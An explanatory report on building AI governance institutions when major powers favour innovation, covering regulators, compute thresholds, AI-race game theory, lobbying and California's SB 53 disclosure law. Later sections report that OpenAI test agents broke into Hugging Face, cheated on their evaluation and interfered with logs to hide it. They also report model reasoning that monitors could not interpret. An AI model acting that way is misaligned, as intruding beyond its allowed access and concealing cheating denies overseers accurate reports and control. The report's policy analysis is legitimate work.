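# Building AI governance institutions when major powers put innovation before safety

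## What AI governance institutions do and what putting innovation first means

AI governance is the laws, standards, agencies and agreements through which governments, companies and international organisations influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Lasting influence usually comes through institutions. An institution is a durable body or set of rules, with a mandate and resources, that shapes what developers or states do. Civil aviation, medicines and nuclear power have strong institutions, but advanced AI has few institutions, and most of them are young and have little power to compel anyone.

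This is partly because many leading governments follow an innovation-first policy, meaning a stated preference for faster AI development and adoption over new binding safety rules. How much oversight that preference rules out depends on the kind of oversight proposed and the government's reasons for objecting.

### Five jobs and the bodies that do them

An institution that oversees a technology can do any of five jobs.

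- It can gather information that outsiders would otherwise lack, through incident reports, product registers or direct tests. Chinese law, for instance, obliges companies to enter certain algorithms in a government register.
- It can set rules, from a technical standard for running a test to a statute with penalties.
- It can check compliance by inspection, audit or measurement. Where the parties to an agreement check on each other, the usual word is verification.
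- It can enforce, with fines, orders to withdraw a product or loss of access to a market.
- It can build agreement on facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it assesses climate research for governments that disagree about policy.

Scholars list these functions differently. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight, because it includes safety research, building frontier AI jointly and sharing access to it. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists "incentivising compliance" where a domestic lawyer would list enforcement. That wording fits relations between states, because no police force can make a great power obey, and a treaty body mostly has to make membership more attractive than leaving.

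Few bodies do all five jobs.

| Body | Main jobs | Example | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets rules, checks, enforces | Cyberspace Administration of China | Its power mostly stops at the border |
| Standards body | Writes technical rules | International Organization for Standardization | Compliance is optional until a law or contract demands it |
| Testing institute | Gathers information about models | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | It often needs the developer's consent |
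| Auditor | Checks compliance | An outside firm with access to a developer's evidence | The developer often pays the bill |
| Treaty organisation | Sets rules for states, checks them | International Atomic Energy Agency | Its members hold the means of enforcement |
| Forum | Builds agreement on facts and aims | Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | It cannot bind anyone |

There are reasons to give some of these jobs to separate institutions. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought advice would politicise the evidence. If a panel also wrote rules, every government that disliked them would have a motive to attack its science.

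The jobs also depend on one another, and gathering information tends to come first. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from 2022, are an example. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes many of the provisions as too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". But the same rules created the algorithm register, and officials learned by running it which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. They later adapted the register for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

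### Frontier models, compute thresholds and two kinds of law

Most proposals for safety rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The models that fit this definition change as the technology advances, but companies need to know in advance whether a law will apply to them. Many lawmakers have therefore turned to compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication.

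South Korea's AI Basic Act places additional safety duties on operators of "high-performance" systems above a compute threshold, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The news site AlgeriaTech reports the threshold as 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to reach it. Small firms and university laboratories rarely come near that figure. The rule is attractive largely because it spares nearly everyone and developers can work out beforehand whether it applies to them.

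Computing thresholds are an imperfect test because computation is only a proxy for capability. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To the extent that better algorithms drive the fall, a later model can match an older one while staying under the threshold. In June 2026, the US government chose a different test. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) defines a "covered frontier model" as one that passes a mark set by the director of the National Security Agency in classified tests of its cyber abilities. This approach tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to run the tests, and developers cannot determine by calculation alone whether a model is covered.

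Rules also differ in legal force. Binding law creates duties that a court or an agency can enforce. Soft law consists of commitments that states or firms make without being legally bound. They can agree to such commitments quickly, but they can also abandon them easily. APEC, whose members include the United States and China, works entirely by voluntary commitment and consensus. Pax Silica, a US-led group of states concerned with supply chains for chips and minerals, is based on a non-binding declaration.

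Binding law can also be mild in practice. South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars) per violation, but AlgeriaTech reports that the fines will not apply until January 2027. The ministry in charge keeps its legal powers to investigate and order changes. However, according to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry has said it will generally not investigate during the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

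### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States is the bluntest about putting innovation first. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He added that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management. His administration has also moved against state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 order on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

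China puts development first but also regulates AI. At the same meeting, President Xi Jinping called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026) and urged that AI remain under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). The national plan for 2026–2030 is mainly about putting AI to productive use. It also calls for stronger algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management throughout a system's life, but *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) notes that the only risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. China has no single national AI law, and its regulators prefer a "small-incision" approach, with separate rules for AI agents, companion chatbots, labelling and so on (Legal 500, *Topics and Regulatory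 Trends in China's AI Governance*, 2026). That may change, as an official of the state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on a comprehensive law (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

The European Union has the broadest AI law, the AI Act, but in 2026 it delayed the requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months.

The United Kingdom has moved away from binding rules. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised them for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, a pledge quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The bill it first planned would have made companies submit models to the government's AI Security Institute for evaluation, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. The legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to Jones (2026) in *King's Speech signals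 diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. It did include a bill for regulatory "sandboxes", in which firms can try out products while the government temporarily relaxes existing rules.

Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that South Korea became the first country to write safety duties for frontier systems into law. The government still calls its approach "minimum regulation". It wants the country to be one of the top three AI powers and presents the act as a way to help achieve that. Start-ups complain that the act's language is vague and that compliance could hold them back.

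### Three reasons for putting innovation first

Officials who put innovation first often treat three separate claims as one: that safety rules do harm, that they come too early, and that they must not bind only one side. Each claim depends on different evidence and leaves room for different institutions.

#### Safety rules do harm

Daniel Lyons (2026) wrote *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, in response to reports that the White House might require government approval of new models. He argues that large incumbents can absorb the cost of approval before release but start-ups cannot, so a licence becomes a barrier to entry. Licensing also pushes the surviving firms toward standardised products. Lyons adds that official approval would give the public a false sense of security, because a large model's behaviour emerges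 from billions of parameters over a nearly infinite range of inputs, and even developers with full access cannot predict or remove their own models' errors.

Lyons prefers lawsuits and self-restraint. His example of self-restraint is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public, which no government had ordered. Internal tests had shown that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave access only to a small group of companies to help them strengthen their defences.

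In April 2023, for example, China's internet regulator proposed a rule that would have done harm. It would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was less strict.

The argument is strongest against licensing. It is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which costs little and keeps nobody out of the market. It also counts against relying on self-restraint, because if developers cannot predict what their own models will do, their restraint rests on the same poor knowledge as a regulator's certificate. Mythos went well because one company looked, found the problem and chose caution. Lawsuits come after the damage, and courts cannot collect more than a company owns.

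#### Safety rules are premature

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Construction Dive, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". This wording implies that some rules would be appropriate at a later stage.

The distinction between risk and uncertainty, which Lyons takes from his colleague Bronwyn Howell, supports this view. A drug has fixed chemical properties, and a trial can estimate how often it does harm. Nobody can yet list the ways a general-purpose model might fail, let alone estimate how likely each one is. A legislator who writes detailed rules under such uncertainty will probably aim at the wrong thing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders around 2017 understood AI mainly as facial recognition, speech recognition and industrial automation. A comprehensive law written then would have been of little use when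 chatbots arrived five years later.

The UN scientific panel warned in its 2026 report that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Rapid change makes waiting riskier, even though it also makes today's rules outdated.

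People who sincerely think AI rules are premature because too little is known have a reason to fund testing institutes, incident reports and scientific panels now. Without them, it is unclear when the "early stage" would end.

#### Safety rules must not bind one side alone

Some argue that if only one country restrains its developers, its rivals will build the same systems a little later. The danger would still arrive, and the careful country would have lost its lead and its influence over how others use the technology. Ho and colleagues, most of whom would like more international oversight, accepted that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it adequately, and that this pressure may grow as AI improves. They proposed an international agreement, with monitoring where feasible.

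This objection is therefore conditional, and it can lead to some of the most ambitious institutions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. These companies compete with one another, but a shared limit would not make any of them fall behind the others.

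The official American language goes further than the conditional argument. In the preamble to the Action Plan, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025), Trump sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government that fears being bound alone could accept a mutual limit, but one that seeks dominance has little reason to accept a limit that freezes its lead or lets a rival catch up. The US also has a large lead in computing power. The UN panel put its share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent. Computing power is only one factor in the race, but a gap that large makes it hard to believe that a reporting duty would hand the lead to China.

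### Heavy intervention without general rules

Governments that hold these positions still intervene in the AI industry. Days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain a US licence before exporting advanced AI chips to customers there. Tanner and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the president ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. That month the government also introduced a voluntary scheme for government access to frontier models before release, and imposed export controls that took Anthropic's newest models off the market for almost three weeks.

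China's record shows the same mixture over a longer period. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which the leadership loosens control when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. From 2020 to 2022, when the leadership was confident, the authorities halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group and fined the online retailer Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they became more accommodating, and the leading legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," as the title of an analysis.

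China's register outlived the crackdown that produced it, but much of what Washington did in 2026 was by executive decision, which the same president or a later one can reverse without Congress. Such decisions can burden a developer as much as regulation does, and they are harder to plan for because no published rule sets out what will prompt the government to intervene.

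## Why competing governments build too little oversight, and what changes their minds

A government may think AI needs more oversight but not impose it because it expects a rival to press ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when that reasoning is sound. Governments also face industry pressure at home and often know less about AI than the companies they would regulate.

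### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The numbers stand for how well each country does.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose whether to race or restrain, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if both restrained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain.

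Now suppose that racing is dangerous for everyone, so that a race by one or both countries lowers each country's payoff by 2. A country that races alone now gets 2 and leaves the other with −1, and if both race, each gets 0. If A expects B to restrain itself, A gets 3 by restraining and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither side gains by leaving it. But if A expects B to race, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by restraining, so mutual racing is stable too. With these numbers, A should restrain itself only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so trust matters a great deal.

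The threat of punishment can also make countries keep an agreement to restrain themselves. Suppose, using the payoffs in the first table, that each side detects cheating with probability p and can then impose a loss L on the cheat. Cheating brings 4 − pL on average and keeping the agreement brings 3, so restraint holds when pL exceeds 1. If the loss is 2, the chance of detection must be above one in two, but if the loss is 5, it only needs to be above one in five. A severe penalty can therefore make up for weak inspection, provided the injured side would impose it.

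### Racing to the Precipice

Developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

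A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is small, a team can overcome almost any skill disadvantage by cutting precautions.

When n teams race without knowing anyone's capability, even their own, they all choose the same safety level s, which is the chance that the winner avoids disaster. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is how much capability matters relative to safety cuts in deciding the winner. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is how much it minds a rival winning. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster.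 The team stops cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

The result changes when every team knows every capability. The leader then sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it took more care than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

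| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing cannot tell when taking a little more risk would decide the race, while a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Open knowledge is safer than private knowledge only in the last row, where the teams are less hostile. Extra competitors usually increase the danger. In the second row, when no team knows anything, increasing the number of teams from two to five would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent.

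This complicates the case for having companies disclose their progress, but it depends on the model's assumptions that the race has one finish line, that teams choose their precautions only once, and that they agree about how dangerous each choice is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. That would make the race more dangerous than the model suggests, because the most optimistic team would cut its precautions the most.

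*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses at some point until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the second version of the two-country game.

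Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also show roughly how risky racing must be before both firms would gain more by keeping pace with safety research. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race and by 10 percent if both keep pace. Keeping pace is then worth more to both once racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year, though each may still be tempted to race ahead alone. That threshold is high, but these firms care only about lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that keeping pace would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society, which a government has more reason to do.

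Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a lead before its rival responds, so pacing becomes harder to sustain. The two findings are compatible. In the older model, a team that knows its rival's progress can use that knowledge only to decide how far to cut its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, teams can keep adjusting, so the same knowledge lets each of them slow down without fear of a surprise. AI companies release one system after another, so this model is closer to their situation. Still, without any understanding about pacing, a company could use its rivals' disclosures only to judge how fast it must move to keep up.

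Human players seem to care a lot about their position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simulated race in which unsafe development was faster but added to the player's own risk. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices. China's leaders have likewise loosened control over technology companies when they felt behind. But the experiment did not test shared danger, which is what makes mutual restraint possible in the two-country game.

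### Whether the US–China contest fits

American politicians often describe a situation like the one in the first table. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," and the Democrat Gary Peters also worried that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

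Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, describes a loop in which insecurity attracts investment, investment raises capability, and each side's gains make the other less secure. Insecure states also avoid binding commitments, so their agreements stay weak and reassure nobody. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In Armstrong's model, such officials would have an enmity close to 1, meaning they consider a rival's win almost as bad as an AI disaster.

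But the first table assumes that China would let its developers race if the United States held back. At the same hearing, Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked why a country that severely restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents loose in its economy. China already makes companies register algorithms, more to keep control at home than to respond to the United States. When a government wants a rule for its own sake, the prisoner's dilemma doesn't apply, because the government has reason to keep the rule whatever its rival does.

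The United States also has a large lead in computing power. In Armstrong's model with open information, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. The American lead is therefore a reason for more care, and it justifies haste only if it is fragile or the aim is to widen it.

The games also treat restraint as a single choice, but some forms of oversight are far more burdensome than others. A country might lose its lead by pausing the training of new models for six months, but not by imposing a light duty such as accident reporting.

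A pause depends largely on whether the main players believe in the shared danger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If they mean it, they are in the second game and would slow down if the others did. But a company that planned to race would also have reason to say this, and company heads do not speak for the US or Chinese government.

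### Lobbying, campaign money and dependence on companies

A safety rule often costs a few companies a lot and benefits everyone else a little. For example, a rule might cost five developers $100 million each and spare 300 million people an expected loss of $5 each. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. Yet each company would have a reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon fighting over $5. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

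The imbalance is reversed for data centres, because their burdens fall on particular communities, which gives neighbours a reason to organise. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the elections of 3 November 2026.

AI money reached those elections mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). The biggest network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The investors Marc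 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

The industry is divided, though. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. Amodei himself gave $1 million to Public First.

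| Race | AI campaign spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $0.86 million for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
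| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and his defeat looked like a success for Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The committees then became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the industry's support against her and called her "Data Center Darline".

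It is hard to tell from these results how much the money achieved. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans. Some of the spending also had other aims. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a strategy of giving small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward their loyalty. Legislators who watched Bores face $8 million of hostile spending may also hesitate to sponsor a similar law. Votes in the next Congress, especially on preemption, will be better evidence of the industry's influence than its record of picking winners.

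Governments also need these companies. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by constraining them. Her example is the internet, which the United States preferred to privatise and exploit for its own power rather than regulate with other states. This dependence makes officials reluctant to impose general rules on companies they count on for national power. Governments can still act against these companies, as in June 2026, when export controls took Anthropic's newest models off the market.

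Officials also know less than the companies do. Altman declined to appear at the September hearing, and senators heard the details of OpenAI's most serious incident from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, worried that policymakers do not know how many such incidents happen, because companies may never report many of them. Sometimes the company does not know about an incident either. OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed two incidents it rated "critical" until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

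### The Collingridge dilemma

More expertise would help, but it would not remove a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments could change a technology's course easily while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, companies and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

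Reddy calls public demand for oversight a "lagging brake" on AI because harm takes time to become visible. Meanwhile, the lobby against regulation grows with investment. Capable models also become cheaper and spread to thousands of organisations, which makes it harder for a regulator to know where to act.

Oversight of AI can go from too early to too late very quickly. At the September hearing, Gallego asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form humans could not clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, answered, "Minus 12 months." A year earlier, researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said they still had no reliable way to monitor it.

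Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that means rules with expiry dates, thresholds an agency can adjust, and early reporting duties that reveal harms sooner.

### How accidents and elections open the way

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments neglect a problem for years and then act on it quickly. He described three largely separate streams: problems that demand attention, proposals that specialists have developed, and politics, including elections and the public mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and advocates have a limited time to get their proposal through. Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026 opened such a window for government review of new models.

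A bigger shock came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

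Politicians responded with very different proposals:

- In July, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reported that it would make leading companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use.
- In August, the Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.
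- In early September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed security standards for AI agents, as Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported.
- A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) covered his plan.
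- At the September hearing, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause.

The accident had made the problem vivid without producing agreement on a solution. Congress also has a poor record of following through. ABC News reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion for AI and safeguards in 2024, and that Congress did little in response. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly.

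The incidents also made OpenAI more willing to admit problems. On 16 September it published six more cases of AI misbehaviour and acknowledged that the industry had not solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This admission makes it harder for opponents of regulation to dismiss the danger as a theory held only by outsiders.

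Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cites a September CNN poll in which over 75 percent of respondents already had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Seven in ten Americans opposed data centres where they live. But people can be concerned about AI without making it a priority, and someone who opposes a local data centre may have no view on auditing frontier models. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found mixed views on AI overall within both parties, but a partisan split on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

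Democrats then took control of both chambers of Congress in the November election, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported. They won at least 258 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). But President Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In a full House that means 290 votes, so 258 Democrats would need 32 Republicans to join them. They would also need Republican votes in the Senate.

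The new majority can hold hearings, subpoena executives and block a preemption bill without President Trump's signature. A substantial AI law would still need either his consent or enough Republicans to break with him, and another serious accident could make either more likely.

### Laws written in a crisis

A policy window favours whoever has a bill ready, even a poor one. Lawmakers unveiled the Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. A shutdown order is useful only if someone notices the misbehaviour in time, and the agents in the Hugging Face case had spent days hiding their activity. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its other incidents. A law that dealt only with shutdown would not speed up detection or disclosure.

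Haste can also produce rules that nobody can obey. Less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, for example, China's regulator proposed requiring companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful. The regulator was able to soften that draft within three months, but mistakes in an American statute are harder to fix because an amendment has to pass Congress and avoid or override a presidential veto.

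Delay also carries risks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that Congress could not wait years for a fully developed scheme. He expects that without a clear statute, courts will produce confusing case law about who is liable for what AI agents do. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had filed the first such case, suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

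Legislators can reduce the risk of passing a bad law in a crisis by doing the drafting beforehand. Subramanyam was able to propose his containment rules as an addition to an existing bill, which other members had already had a chance to examine. A law passed in a hurry can also set a deadline for Congress to review it, and require companies to report the incidents Congress will need to consider.

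## Disclosure and incident-reporting laws, and the fight over state rules

A disclosure law requires AI developers to tell the public or the government how they handle danger, but doesn't forbid them to build anything. Such laws are easier to pass than most safety rules when governments put innovation first. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to build in the ability to shut down their models and let the state sue them over severe harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with transparency and gathering the evidence that later regulation will need, without freezing the technology.

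### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer". Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) groups the main duties into four:

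- A large developer must publish a safety framework. It explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it uses, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it manages models it uses only internally.
- When it releases a model, it must publish its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
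- It must report critical safety incidents to the same office.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses. A single incident counts as "catastrophic" only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without supervision or escaped control.

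Each company writes its own framework and the law requires the company to follow it, so legislators did not have to decide which precautions work. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but a company runs less risk of a penalty if its promises are vague. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

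Within weeks, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

### What counts as an incident

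SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

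This list is so narrow that it may not cover one of the year's most alarming AI incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Unless the break-in hurt someone or did more than $1 billion in damage, only the fourth kind of incident could apply. OpenAI's agents did interfere with logs to hide their cheating, and the company had designed the test to measure their cyber skills, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that the behaviour did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

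An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined incidents more widely. It covered listed events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a model acting without a user's request. Aviation regulators similarly collect reports of near misses, because these are more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the incident. OpenAI took months to discover some of its worst incidents. A duty to monitor models would have helped with those, but a shorter reporting deadline would not.

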